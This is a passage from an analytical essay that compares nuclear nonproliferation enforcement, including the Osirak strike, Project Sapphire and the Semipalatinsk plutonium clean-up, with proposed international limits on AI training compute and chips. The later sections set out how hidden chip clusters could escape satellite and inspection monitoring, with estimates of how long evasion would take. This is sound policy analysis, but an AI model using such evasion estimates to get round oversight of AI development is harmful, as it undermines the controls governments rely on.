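Reiter thinks outsiders would have noticed Iraq making plutonium in any case. To make enough for one bomb, Iraq would have had to move heavy, highly radioactive uranium rods in or out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times. French technicians worked there constantly and sent daily reports. Making plutonium would also have required extra fuel from France, which could have cut off the supply. France was planning to replace the weapons-grade fuel it first delivered with fuel that could not be used in a bomb. Roger Richter, a former IAEA inspector, and others replied that Iraq could keep inspectors away or black out the cameras on the pretext of wartime safety. Iraq did block inspectors for some months after an Iranian raid in 1980, though some French technicians remained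 and the IAEA later accounted for all the fuel.

After the attack, Saddam released the physicist Jafar Dhia Jafar from prison to work on a secret weapons programme. According to Reiter, the nuclear effort grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. These figures appear to come from Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi scientist who defected. Several people accused Hamza of exaggerating, but Davis and Kay also counted about 7,000 scientists. Soviet intelligence taught the Iraqis how to disguise and disperse their buildings. Jafar persuaded Saddam not to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, arguing, "Better we stay inside and learn how to deceive them."

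Tamsett reads the same history as a success. Without the reactor, Iraq had to enrich uranium, which proved so difficult that it still had no bomb in 1991. Reiter replies that Iraq was making progress. Jafar expected a plant with 1,000 centrifuges to be ready by 1993 or 1994, and the former inspector David Albright estimated that Iraq would have had enough uranium for two bombs by 1995. Reiter also thinks problems with the weapon's design would have kept Iraq from having a bomb by 1991, whichever material it used.

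Drawing on new Iraqi sources, Braut-Hegghammer concluded in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that the attack on Osirak forced Iraq onto a slower technical route but also triggered a secret weapons programme that had not existed before. In a policy brief for International Security, *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* (2011), she adds that Iraq wanted to gain experience at Osirak that would be useful if it later acquired a more suitable reactor without inspectors, and had not intended to make plutonium for weapons at Osirak itself.

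The main uncertainty is what Saddam would have done if Israel had left the reactor alone. Reiter writes that Saddam ordered his scientists to build a bomb in December 1979. If so, Iraq already wanted a bomb, and the attack changed only how and how urgently it pursued one. Iraq might have turned to secret work anyway once inspections hindered it. But Reiter cites only Hamza's memoir for the order. Braut-Hegghammer's account is better supported, so the attack probably did help create the secret programme.

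The case gives the critics only limited support. The Non-Proliferation Treaty allowed Iraq to have the reactor, and the reactor was open to inspectors. Iraq concluded from the bombing, which no inspector had requested, that a visible facility was a target. A ban enforced by inspections and trade penalties would not necessarily have the same effect. The threat of force can even lead a state to disclose weapons, as when Syria declared chemical stocks in 2013 under threat of American air strikes.

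The result of an attack may also depend on how advanced the programme is. Braut-Hegghammer suggests that a state with few facilities may give up because rebuilding costs too much. A state that is close to producing its own bomb material may slow down or try harder. One that can already produce it knows how to rebuild and has a new reason to want a deterrent. Syria was in the first group when it lost its secret reactor at al-Kibar in 2007, and Iran was in the last in 2025. Braut-Hegghammer warned in 2011 that attacking Iran could speed up its acquisition of a bomb. There is no public evidence that this has happened. But an attack can also create a false sense of security, and the loss of inspections increases that danger.

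### How much delay attacks have bought

*Attacking the Atom* (Kreps and Fuhrmann, 2011) examined 16 attacks on nuclear facilities between 1942 and 2007. It found that peacetime attacks delayed the target's programme only modestly. Wartime attacks did less, because aircraft missed their targets or planners did not know where the important sites were. In the 1991 Gulf War, for example, American bombers left some Iraqi facilities untouched because the United States did not know about them.

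The finding about peacetime attacks rests on only two cases. Fuhrmann and Kreps list them in a summary of their work, *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (2012), as Israel's raids on Osirak and on the Syrian reactor. Scholars still disagree about the Osirak raid. Two cases are too few for any statistical method to estimate the average delay reliably.

Fuhrmann and Kreps also point out that attacks have worked best when the target was still far from building a bomb, which is when they are hardest to justify under international law. A government that waits for clear proof of a violation will have a stronger legal case, but its attack will be less likely to succeed.

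Whether governments attack depends mainly on how threatened they feel. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) studied every case they could find between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. States were more likely to do so if they had a history of violent conflict with the target, if the target was highly autocratic, or if the two states' foreign policies conflicted. The prospect of retaliation or international condemnation seemed to make little difference.

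Individual cases complicate that last finding. Indira Gandhi approved an attack on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta in the 1980s, but India called it off at the last minute, partly because officials feared condemnation. The United States decided against bombing China in the 1960s and North Korea in 1994, partly because of the military consequences. The data combine attacks with plans that governments abandoned, so the threat of retaliation may do little to stop governments from considering an attack but still influence their final decision.

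In 2012 Fuhrmann and Kreps thought an attack on Iran was less likely than the press implied, because neither Israel nor the United States had fought a war with Iran. Israel and Iran attacked each other directly in 2024, the year before the Israeli bombing, so the bombing is consistent with their theory. The two scholars also expected an attack to work less well than the one on Osirak, because Iran had spread out its facilities, might have hidden others, and had enough experts to rebuild without much foreign help. Inspectors have yet to locate the enrichment plant at Isfahan, which is the kind of problem Fuhrmann and Kreps had in mind.

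### Non-members and powerful friends

Four of the nine states with nuclear weapons are now outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. North Korea left, and India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, so inspectors could not catch those three breaking it. Other governments can still punish all four, but they have to agree that nuclear weapons matter more than whatever else they want from these states.

States often don't agree on how to respond to a violation. The United States cut off aid to Pakistan in 1979 because of its enrichment programme. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December, the United States needed Pakistan's help and restored the aid. It cut aid again in 1990, when Soviet troops had left and Pakistan could probably already build a bomb. In the deterrence condition, the probability of detection, p, was close to one throughout the 1980s, and the probability of punishment,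 q, was close to zero. Miller's theory allows for this, since a threat of sanctions deters only while it is credible.

The Soviet Union had a similar experience with South Africa, which had not yet joined the treaty in the 1970s. According to Fuhrmann, the Soviets detected apparent preparations for a nuclear test and asked the United States to help attack one of South Africa's main nuclear plants. The Americans did not respond positively.

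Anderson, Bell and Tretter (2023), in *The End of Inhibition?*, credit American pressure with helping to slow the spread of nuclear weapons since 1945 but argue that this pressure is becoming less effective. If they are right, Miller's results may overstate what the same threats can achieve now, because his data end in 2000.

Treaty members can also escape punishment if a permanent member of the Security Council protects them, and a permanent member can always protect itself. Russia and China supported UN sanctions against North Korea for years, but in 2022 they vetoed new ones. In 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel of experts that monitored the existing sanctions, which removed a source of evidence about the ships and companies that helped North Korea evade them.

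The 2015 agreement with Iran avoided this problem by making the return of sanctions automatic, but it could not make Russia and China enforce them. In September 2026 the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. When the Council met the following month, Russia and China voted against putting the matter on the agenda, according to Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access* (2026). Pakistan and Somalia abstained, and the other 11 members voted in favour. The meeting went ahead because no state can veto a procedural vote, but Russia or China could veto any new sanctions.

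## Cooperative threat reduction after the Soviet collapse

Sanctions and air strikes make a forbidden weapon harder to pursue. Cooperative threat reduction instead relies on the owner's consent, so nobody has to catch a violator first. It directly reduces the danger that remains under a partial ban, because once uranium has left a country, no local thief, smuggler or future government can use it.

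The main example dates from the collapse of the Soviet Union in December 1991, which left its roughly 10,000 long-range nuclear weapons divided among Russia, Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus. Many of the people who guarded or designed the weapons no longer earned enough to live on. This was dangerous even if none of the four governments cheated.

### The Nunn-Lugar programme

In late 1991 two American senators, Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, persuaded Congress to let the Pentagon spend up to $400 million of its budget on securing and destroying Soviet weapons. The Nunn-Lugar programme later expanded to include jobs for weapons scientists, according to the Arms Control Association, and the Energy and State departments added their own programmes. Congress appropriated a total of more than $7 billion over about a decade, according to the National Academies, which advise the American government on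 science. By 2012 the total was well over $10 billion.

Little of this aid reached the recipient governments as cash. The Pentagon mostly hired American contractors, who supplied equipment and employed local firms to cut up missiles and submarines. An agreement with each country exempted the work from local taxes and let American officials examine how the recipients used the equipment. Missiles and silos were the easiest to check, because the START treaty already gave American inspectors the right to confirm their destruction.

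Lugar's office published a running tally of the results. These are its approximate totals for the former Soviet Union when the main agreement with Russia was about to expire in 2013.

| Item | Number |
|---|---|
| Long-range nuclear warheads taken out of service | 7,600 |
| Land-based long-range missiles destroyed | 900 |
| Submarine-launched missiles destroyed | 680 |
| Missile silos destroyed | 500 |
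| Bombers destroyed | 155 |
| Missile submarines destroyed | 33 |

The figure for warheads is less well verified than the others. Russia removed warheads from missiles and sent them to storage, but Americans never watched it take one apart. The United States also spent more than $300 million on a fortified plutonium store at Mayak in the Urals. Russia put about 25 tonnes of plutonium there, but the two governments never agreed on how American visitors could confirm that it came from weapons.

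For chemical weapons, the largest project was a destruction plant at Shchuchye in Siberia, to which the United States contributed about $1 billion. The depot there held some 5,500 tonnes of nerve agent, about 14 percent of the 40,000 tonnes of chemical agent that Russia had declared. Much of it was in artillery shells small enough to carry. The plant finished destroying the stockpile in 2015, after American funding had ended.

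### Project Sapphire

According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Project Sapphire*, Kazakh officials working out what the Soviet Union had left behind found highly enriched uranium in 1992 at the Ulba Metallurgical Plant in the closed city of Ust-Kamenogorsk. The uranium was left over from a submarine project that had ended in 1981. RFE/RL's *Project Sapphire* reports that the plant's director, Vitaly Mette, approached Andy Weber, a young American diplomat, in 1993 and offered to sell about 600 kilograms.

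Weber visited the plant in March 1994 with Elwood Gift, an American uranium expert (National Security Archive, 2014). Their samples showed that the uranium was about 90 percent uranium-235. A buyer would therefore not have needed an enrichment plant. Iraq's bomb programme had spent most of a decade on enrichment. The Los Angeles Times (1994) reported that Iran had already tried to buy Kazakhstan's uranium.

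Kazakhstan had several reasons to give up the uranium. It had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a state without nuclear weapons in December 1993, and Kassenova (2022) notes in *Project Sapphire* that the plant was close to bankruptcy. The United States paid around $25 million in money and aid.

In October 1994 three American military cargo planes brought a team and its equipment to Ust-Kamenogorsk. The uranium was in about 2,200 kilograms of metal chunks, pellets, fuel rods and contaminated graphite. The team spent about five weeks repacking it into containers safe to fly. Lorries took the containers from the plant to the airport at three o'clock one November morning. Planes carried them to Delaware, and guarded convoys drove them to the Oak Ridge nuclear complex in Tennessee. Television networks learned of the operation the day before the last convoy arrived, and officials asked them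 to hold the story.

Six hundred kilograms at this enrichment contains about 540 kilograms of uranium-235, or nearly 22 significant quantities. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2023) gives a similar estimate of about 20 bombs. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Ulba Metallurgical Plant* puts the uranium's weight at 581 kilograms, while Harrell and Hoffman, who studied the nuclear clean-up in Kazakhstan, put it at 604. The difference is almost enough for another bomb, but it probably reflects different measurements rather than a loss.

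The operation took only about a year from Mette's offer. The National Interest's *Celebrating the Success of Project Sapphire* attributes this speed partly to favourable circumstances and trust between the governments. Kazakhstan wanted to be rid of the uranium, and Russia says it knew about the transfer and let it happen.

### Plutonium in the tunnels at Semipalatinsk

The Soviet Union carried out 456 nuclear tests at Semipalatinsk, on the Kazakh steppe, 209 of them in tunnels under Degelen Mountain. A full nuclear explosion mixes the leftover plutonium with tonnes of rock, making it very hard to recover. But *Plutonium Mountain* (Harrell and Hoffman, 2013) explains that in some experiments scientists set off conventional explosives next to plutonium without causing a large nuclear blast, and that some bombs failed to detonate. These tests left plutonium that somebody could collect, and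 the scientists abandoned it when they left.

From 1993 the United States spent $6 million on plugging 181 tunnels so that nobody could resume nuclear testing in them. Crews could go only 50 metres into each tunnel and left the plutonium where it was, though many American officials thought the work had also solved the problem of loose nuclear material. Local people who had lost their jobs began drilling around the plugs and digging up copper cable and steel rails to sell. By 2003 scavengers had broken into more than 70 percent of the tunnels.

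In a November 1995 memo, Danny Stillman of Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, had warned of a possible "Pu mine" (plutonium mine). He thought making the site safe might cost up to $1 million. Little happened until April 1998, when Siegfried Hecker, who had just retired as the laboratory's director, visited the site. He found an unguarded gate and miles of trenches that only heavy machinery could have dug. Hecker (2023) recalls that his Kazakh hosts weren't sure they had a legal right to stop the digging.

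Only Russian scientists knew where the plutonium was. Their government feared that Kazakhstan would demand an expensive clean-up and that the Americans wanted to spy. Hecker took his photographs of the trenches to Radi Ilkaev, the head of a Russian weapons laboratory. The next day Ilkaev introduced him to two scientists who had worked at the site. In 1999 the three countries' scientists agreed that the United States would pay, Russia would provide the information and Kazakhstan would do the fieldwork. American scientists could use an instrument to confirm that plutonium was present, but they had to erase the readings immediately so that they would not learn the exact mix of isotopes in Russian bombs.

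Russia didn't want the plutonium back, so it agreed with Kazakhstan and the United States to bury the material more securely. In August 2000 crews began to build a concrete dome over a group of shallow holes. They stopped for the winter and could not resume in spring, because the new Bush administration was reviewing the whole programme and the legal agreement with Kazakhstan had lapsed. The unfinished dome showed scavengers where to dig, and they broke into some of the holes. Russian scientists concluded that nobody had taken any plutonium, but they could tell only because they had happened to survey the holes beforehand. Crews finished the dome in August 2003.

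Russia revealed the other locations a few at a time as its scientists came to trust the Americans. In April 2005 it disclosed that the mountain still held about 100 kilograms of recoverable plutonium, more than 12 significant quantities, along with components that could have helped someone build a sophisticated bomb. Russia took back two of the most sensitive items, and crews sealed the rest in a special cement. They added iron to some of it to make the plutonium harder to extract, though scientists disagree about how well this works.

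The work ended in October 2012, after 17 years and $150 million. Harrell and Hoffman found no evidence that anyone had stolen plutonium, although scavengers had come within yards of it and opened two of the containers. Within months, a Kazakh survey found five more areas where the plutonium was concentrated enough to be a risk. The site will need guards for as long as the plutonium lasts, and its half-life is about 24,000 years.

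All three governments also kept the operation from the IAEA, at least officially. Kazakhstan had a legal duty to declare the plutonium, but the governments called it "nuclear waste" in their documents. Olli Heinonen, then the agency's head of safeguards, said he was briefed informally and thought the approach reasonable. The operation made the plutonium much harder to steal but left Kazakhstan's declaration incomplete, which would be serious if a less trusted government did the same.

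### Turning bomb uranium into reactor fuel

The largest removal of weapons material came through a commercial deal. In October 1991 the MIT physicist Thomas Neff proposed in The New York Times that the United States buy uranium from Soviet warheads and use it in power stations. In 1993 the United States and Russia agreed that Russia would dilute 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and sell the result as reactor fuel.

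Russian plants mixed the weapons uranium with uranium that was only slightly enriched. If h, p and d are the fractions of uranium-235 in the weapons uranium, the product and the diluting material, then

diluting material = weapons uranium × (h − p) / (p − d).

Diluting one kilogram of uranium from 90 percent enrichment to 4.5 percent takes 28.5 kilograms of uranium enriched to 1.5 percent. Over the whole deal, 500 tonnes of weapons-grade uranium became more than 14,000 tonnes of reactor fuel. American monitors visited the Russian plants, and instruments on the pipes measured how much uranium flowed through and how enriched it was. The monitors could confirm that weapons-grade uranium went in and reactor fuel came out, but not that the uranium had come from a particular warhead.

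The last shipment of Russian uranium fuel reached the United States in December 2013. For much of the deal's 20 years, the fuel generated about a tenth of America's electricity, and Russia earned roughly $17 billion. Officials usually describe the 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium covered by the deal as 20,000 warheads, which assumes 25 kilograms in each. Russia could not easily reverse the sale, since the fuel had gone into American reactors. But outside estimates suggest that Russia still has more than 600 tonnes of highly enriched uranium, so the deal removed less than half of its stock.

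### Paying weapons scientists

Weapons scientists keep their expertise even after governments have counted and removed the uranium. In 1992 the United States, the European Community, Japan and Russia agreed to set up the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow, and a similar centre followed in Kyiv. Former weapons scientists proposed civilian research projects, and the centres paid those they selected directly, so that their institutes could not keep the money. The Moscow centre eventually supported some 70,000 scientists and technicians at a cost of more than $800 million. Some proposals for limiting AI include similar offers to AI researchers.

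Deborah Yarsike Ball, of an American weapons laboratory, and the sociologist Theodore Gerber tested whether such grants worked by surveying 602 physicists, biologists and chemists at 20 Russian institutes (*Russian Scientists and Rogue States*, 2005). In a lecture on the results, *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, Ball said that half the scientists had received Western grants, 12 percent had applied without success and 38 percent had never applied.

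About a fifth of the 602 scientists surveyed said they would consider moving to work in Iran, Iraq, North Korea or Syria. The share was 12 percent among those with Western grants and 25 percent among the others. If the scientists were a random sample, the true difference would probably be between 7 and 19 percentage points, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

It's less clear that the grants caused the difference. Scientists who win Western grants may be better known abroad and have more attractive places to go than North Korea. The unsuccessful applicants would make a fairer comparison, but there were only about 72 of them. A conference paper also called *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?* offers some evidence against the idea that grants merely identified the ablest scientists. If they did, Russian grants should have had some of the same effect, but they did not reduce scientists' willingness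 to go. Western grants might still have attracted people who already preferred the West.

A larger problem is that people who say they would consider a job may not take it. Some respondents may have imagined ordinary civilian research in Iran, while others may have hidden an interest in weapons work. The American programme that paid for the grants also paid for the survey. The Russian nuclear ministry refused access to its institutes, so the survey missed many of the people who knew most about bombs. Tikhonov (2001) did survey staff in five Russian nuclear cities and three missile enterprises, and he also saw a high potential for weapons experts to sell their services.

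Schweitzer's *Swords into Market Shares* (2000) reports that few Russian weapons scientists had sold secrets, although tens of thousands had left their laboratories for other work. His evidence covers only known cases. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* reports that about 300 scientists from Biopreparat, the Soviet germ-weapons organisation, had emigrated, and that nobody knew how many had gone to countries that might want such weapons. Igor Domaradskij, who had directed a Biopreparat institute, wrote that he was so desperate for work in March 1992 that he offered his services to the Chinese embassy.

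Scientists can also pass on knowledge without emigrating. In 1998 the Russian government closed a course for Iranian students at a technical university in St Petersburg on grounds of national security (Parrish and Robinson 2000). The National Academies warned that even one or two people like Klaus Fuchs, the physicist who gave the Soviet Union secrets from the Manhattan Project, could do serious damage.

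This is the critics' third premise applied to people. Suppose that 10,000 scientists each have a one in 5,000 chance of selling an important secret. The chance of at least one sale is about 86 percent. If grants halve each scientist's chance, that figure falls only to 63 percent, though the expected number of sales falls from two to one. Grants are therefore a poor safeguard if a single leak is enough. They are more useful against a programme like Iraq's, which needed thousands of experts and so had to hire repeatedly.

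### Did the money free Russia to build new weapons?

Every dollar the United States spent on scrapping old Russian missiles potentially freed a dollar for Russia to spend on new ones. The seriousness of this objection depends on what Russia would have done without the help. If a job costs $100 million and Russia would have spent $30 million on it, the aid frees $30 million, but if Russia would have left the job undone, the aid frees nothing. Semipalatinsk is an example of a job Russia would have left undone, because Ilkaev at first told Hecker that Russia never wanted to go back there.

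The objection is stronger for missiles that Russia had to destroy under START, since Russia might eventually have found the money to destroy them itself. It is strongest for the uranium deal, in which billions of dollars went to the ministry that also built Russia's warheads. But Russia had far more weapons uranium than it needed, and it could not have used the money to get that uranium back.

Grants to scientists raised the same concern, because many recipients still worked at military institutes. A critic quoted by the Lincoln Daily News (2011) said supporting these institutes had probably undone whatever good the Moscow centre had achieved. Its director, Adriaan van der Meer, replied that the centre had created a civilian research community almost from scratch in a country where 85 percent of scientists had once worked in military laboratories.

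The programme also worked only where the host country allowed it. The Pentagon spent nearly $100 million on a plant to neutralise toxic fuel from scrapped Russian missiles, then learned in 2002 that Russia had used the fuel to launch commercial satellites. The Russian army never opened its germ-weapons laboratories to the programme. A state determined to keep a secret arsenal won't invite foreigners to dismantle it, so threat reduction can't replace inspections. But it can leave less for such a state to buy, as when the uranium from Ulba went to Tennessee instead of Iran.

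Nobody can prove what would have happened without the programme. In a 1994 study, the Office of Technology Assessment thought that Western aid could reduce particular risks but might have only a marginal influence on events in the former Soviet Union as a whole. Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus had given up their nuclear weapons by the end of 1996, but aid was not their only motive, since they also wanted recognition, security assurances and reactor fuel. The evidence from Semipalatinsk is mixed. Scavengers nearly reached unguarded plutonium there, but no buyer is known to have sought it in two decades.

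The programme could have been worthwhile even if it probably prevented nothing. If all the work cost $15 billion and a nuclear explosion in a city would cost $1 trillion, the programme would have broken even by reducing the chance of one such explosion by 1.5 percentage points. Nobody can measure a change that small, so neither supporters nor critics can show whether it happened.

### Why Russia left, and what remains

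By 2012 Russia was much richer than in 1992 and no longer wanted to look like a country that needed American help. It also disliked giving foreigners access to its military sites, and objected to terms that protected American contractors from paying for accidents. In October 2012 it announced that it would not renew the main agreement, which expired the following June. A narrower agreement let some work on nuclear security continue, but relations collapsed after Russia seized Crimea in 2014, and at the end of that year Russia stopped most of the remaining work. It had already decided to leave the Moscow science centre, which moved to Kazakhstan.

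The Pentagon's programme continues elsewhere, on a budget of around $300 million a year in the mid-2020s. Congress has allowed it to work outside the former Soviet Union since 2003, and it later paid for equipment that destroyed Syrian chemicals at sea. Its largest task now is helping laboratories in Africa, Asia and the former Soviet republics guard dangerous germs and detect disease outbreaks. It also trains border guards and improves security for nuclear and chemical materials.

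This work has made the programme a target of accusations. In 2022 Russia claimed that American-funded laboratories in Ukraine were developing biological weapons. The United States and Ukraine denied this. Russia asked the UN Security Council to investigate, but only China voted with it. There were no treaty inspectors to examine the laboratories, so nobody could settle the matter.

In 2026 Kazakhstan offered to store Iran's enriched uranium at the Ulba plant as part of a peace deal between Iran and the United States, according to RFE/RL. Iran would have to agree to hand over its uranium, as Kazakhstan did in 1994. But Mette let his visitors see and sample the uranium at Ulba, while Iran still keeps inspectors away from its stock.

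## Limits on AI chips, data centres and research

Companies train advanced AI models on thousands of specialised chips, which are expensive, come from very few factories and use a great deal of electricity. Most proposals to limit AI therefore try to control the chips, much as nuclear safeguards control uranium and plutonium. They usually measure chips in H100-equivalents, a unit equal to the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. The comparison with uranium is imperfect because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models on fewer chips, while physics roughly fixes how much uranium a bomb needs.

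### The rival that never joins

Reynolds expected controls on AI to push research into the hands of unaccountable scientists. American politicians now make a version of this argument about China, which would not need to hide its research. Baker and colleagues quote a senior American legislator who feared that if regulation was too aggressive, "we'll wind up ceding ground to China." In November 2026 Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers use for cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). His argument is the critics' fourth premise, that a ban deprives responsible people of their defences.

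Better inspections alone can't answer this argument, because the rival is outside the ban and carries on in the open. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) accept much of this argument. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and want to halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, because they think such AI could cause human extinction. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if only the United States and China paused, somebody else would probably catch up within a couple of years. They conclude that the two countries have to lead a coalition that brings in or restrains everyone else.

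They reply that advanced AI will probably help people make some weapons that are cheap to use and too hard to defend against, possibly including biological weapons. Even where defenders would eventually win, attackers may be ready first. They are claiming that H₀ is close to H₁ in the inequality for when a ban does more harm than good, so almost any cut in the chance of disaster is worth having. Their agreement would also let people keep using existing models, including for defence. Bessent's point still applies to an agreement that China might break, because the United States would have given up its lead in return for promises.

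Scher and colleagues assume, as Merkle does, that one successful evader could be enough to endanger everyone, because they believe superintelligence would be a threat wherever it was built. This is the weak spot in their proposal, and it makes their case for a ban depend on evaders needing too many chips to finish in secret.

### What the draft agreement would ban

The draft measures a training run, the computation that produces a model, by its total arithmetic operations. Runs above 10^24 operations would be illegal, those between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. Any group of chips with more capacity than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility.

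These limits fit together reasonably well, because the owner of a small unmonitored group of chips could break the rule on approval within weeks but would need years to break the outright ban. An H100 can do roughly 10^15 operations a second in the arithmetic that developers commonly use for training. If a training run achieves 40 percent of that, 16 chips would take 18 days to reach 10^22 operations and about five years to reach 10^24.

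The upper limit is low. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as many operations as the limit allows, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about five times as many. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious figure because nobody knows how much computing would produce a dangerous model. AI has no equivalent of the IAEA's significant quantity, which is at least based on knowledge of how bombs work.

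The draft would also restrict research and control exports of chips and chipmaking equipment. It would punish violators, starting with diplomacy and sanctions and going as far as disrupting a forbidden project. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement would mean giving up useful technology, risking leaks of secrets and creating powers that governments could abuse. They also say bans are not usually the best way to deal with dangerous technologies. They saw no political will for the full agreement in 2025 and suggested starting with transparency measures.

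### New chips and monitored chips

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides enforcing such agreements into three tasks: controlling new chips, keeping monitored chips compliant and finding hidden ones. Koopmanschap and Barten work at the Existential Risk Observatory, which, like Scher's institute, is worried about catastrophes from AI. They compare eight proposals and find that most attention has gone to monitored chips.

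New AI chips are easier to control than most dual-use goods because so few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan produces almost all the most advanced processors and dominates packaging them for AI. Three companies supply the high-speed memory, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Nobody could currently build a secret factory for such chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a monitored data centre, and that governments could halt production if tracking failed.

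Existing controls on chips have been less impressive. In November 2026 Trump ordered a crackdown on companies suspected of illegally sending advanced Nvidia chips to China, the third time that year he had authorised one, according to Business Today's *Nvidia chip row effect?* His commerce secretary reportedly opposed it. The Commerce Department also tightened its rules, including those on overseas data centres where Chinese companies can rent computing power. That month the United States and nine partners signed a declaration on cooperating against the theft and smuggling of AI technology, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). The partners did not include Taiwan or the Netherlands.

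One country imposes these controls on another, so they are weak evidence of how well tracking would work if both had agreed to it. They may also make tracking harder. Bessent said that China had ordered few of the most advanced chips it could legally buy, because it was trying to develop its own. He thought China was probably many years behind. If it succeeds, there will be more factories to monitor under a future agreement, partly because of the controls. The bombing of Osirak similarly pushed Iraq towards secret enrichment.

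Keeping monitored chips compliant should be easier still. Inspectors would be on site, with cameras, power measurements and checks on declared computations. If these gave too little assurance, inspectors could have the building's power cut off, a last resort that Koopmanschap and Barten consider reliable. But it requires owners to gather their chips into monitored facilities first, and of the eight proposals, only the draft by Scher and colleagues includes that step.

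It also assumes that the host government lets the inspectors stay. A state that expelled them would still have its chips, as North Korea still had its fuel rods. A million H100s working at 40 percent of their capacity could complete a run of 10^27 operations, a thousand times the draft's limit, in about a month. Scher and colleagues discuss the objection that this leaves too little breakout time. They write that a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild if governments dismantled the chips and the factories. Their proposal keeps the chips so that people can go on using existing AI, and relies on strong verification and a willingness to enforce the rules. That willingness is hard to take for granted after North Korea and Iran.

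### The chips nobody can place

Koopmanschap and Barten take their count of chips from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry. Of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide, Epoch traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. It identified the facilities housing only about three million, or 15 percent of the worldwide total. That share is low partly because Epoch relied on public sources and looked only for the largest facilities. A government with the power to demand records should be able to locate many more.

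Of the other 4.5 million chips, about 1.1 million are attributed to China as a whole, and the rest belong to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these too, which would leave around a million unaccounted for. They treat that as a rough upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

Merkle's 0.01 percent of 20.2 million chips is about 2,000 chips. The million chips missing from a public database are roughly 5 percent of the total, or about 500 times as many. Current knowledge therefore falls far short of the standard the critics demand, although a chip missing from a public database is not necessarily hidden.

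How the chips are distributed matters, as it did for uranium. If 126 owners each had 16 H100s, they would have about 2,000 in total without any of them exceeding the draft's limit. They could still pose a risk if they learned to train one model together over ordinary internet connections. An agreement might therefore also prohibit research on decentralised training.

### How small a data centre satellites can find

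Satellites reliably find data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts of electricity, enough for roughly 10,000 H100 chips, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. A data centre of this size needs a large cooling plant, which looks out of place on a fairly small building. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks much like a hospital's, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container.

The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single study, in which Joshua Clymer built a program to recognise data centres in satellite images. The program found every data centre above 10 megawatts in his sample and missed all four below that size. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that Clymer was one researcher using public images, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find much smaller sites.

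Electricity records have a similar weakness. By one estimate, the world has between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, but 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Inspectors making 500 visits a year could see all the large ones within three years, but would need 20 to 60 years to see the whole group. The operator of a hidden facility would also probably not declare it as a data centre.

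These estimates assume that the owner isn't trying to hide the data centre. If the owner is, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out a secret facility with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the top of that range would be hard to conceal. Iraq hid its nuclear programme for a decade, and a data centre needs far fewer people.

How much a hidden data centre matters depends on what its owner is trying to do. Four of the eight proposals limit the number of operations used in training. The draft by Scher and colleagues has the lowest limit, 10^24. One other proposal sets it at 10^25, and two set it at 10^27. The table shows how long a hidden group of H100s running at 40 percent of capacity would take to reach each limit.

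| Hidden H100s | 10^24 operations | 10^25 operations | 10^27 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 months | 8 years | 800 years |
| 2,000 | 2 weeks | 5 months | 40 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 4 weeks | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 10 months |

With 0.01 percent of the world's chips, an evader could exceed the strictest limit in two weeks. No inspectorate could detect that and organise a response in time. But models beyond this limit are already in wide use, so exceeding it once would not be a disaster. The limit is a safety margin, and whether verification works depends on how long an evader would need to develop dangerous AI.

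Suppose danger begins at 10^27 operations. An evader with 10,000 hidden chips would need eight years to reach that threshold. If outsiders have a 30 percent chance of discovering the project each year and need one year to respond, they have about a 92 percent chance of stopping it in time. An evader with 100,000 hidden chips would finish in ten months, before a response could take effect. In this example, the largest facility that might stay hidden is too large to tolerate, so Brown's double bind fails. It would hold if inspectors could reliably find every facility with more than 10,000 chips.

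### Three proposals for checking compliance

One of Koopmanschap and Barten's eight proposals is *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Like the survey by Baker and colleagues, it describes verification methods and leaves negotiators to set the limit. The table compares the report and the survey with the draft agreement.

| | Scher and colleagues | Oxford report | Baker and colleagues |
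|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on training | 10^24 operations | None | None, but the methods suit projects that use thousands of chips for months |
| New chips | Tracking, production caps and export controls | Tracking and factory inspections | Tracking |
| Known chips | Monitored facilities for any group above 16 H100-equivalents, with inspectors on site | Inspectors, cameras, devices on and around the chips, and licences | Security features in chips, taps on network cables, and sensors |
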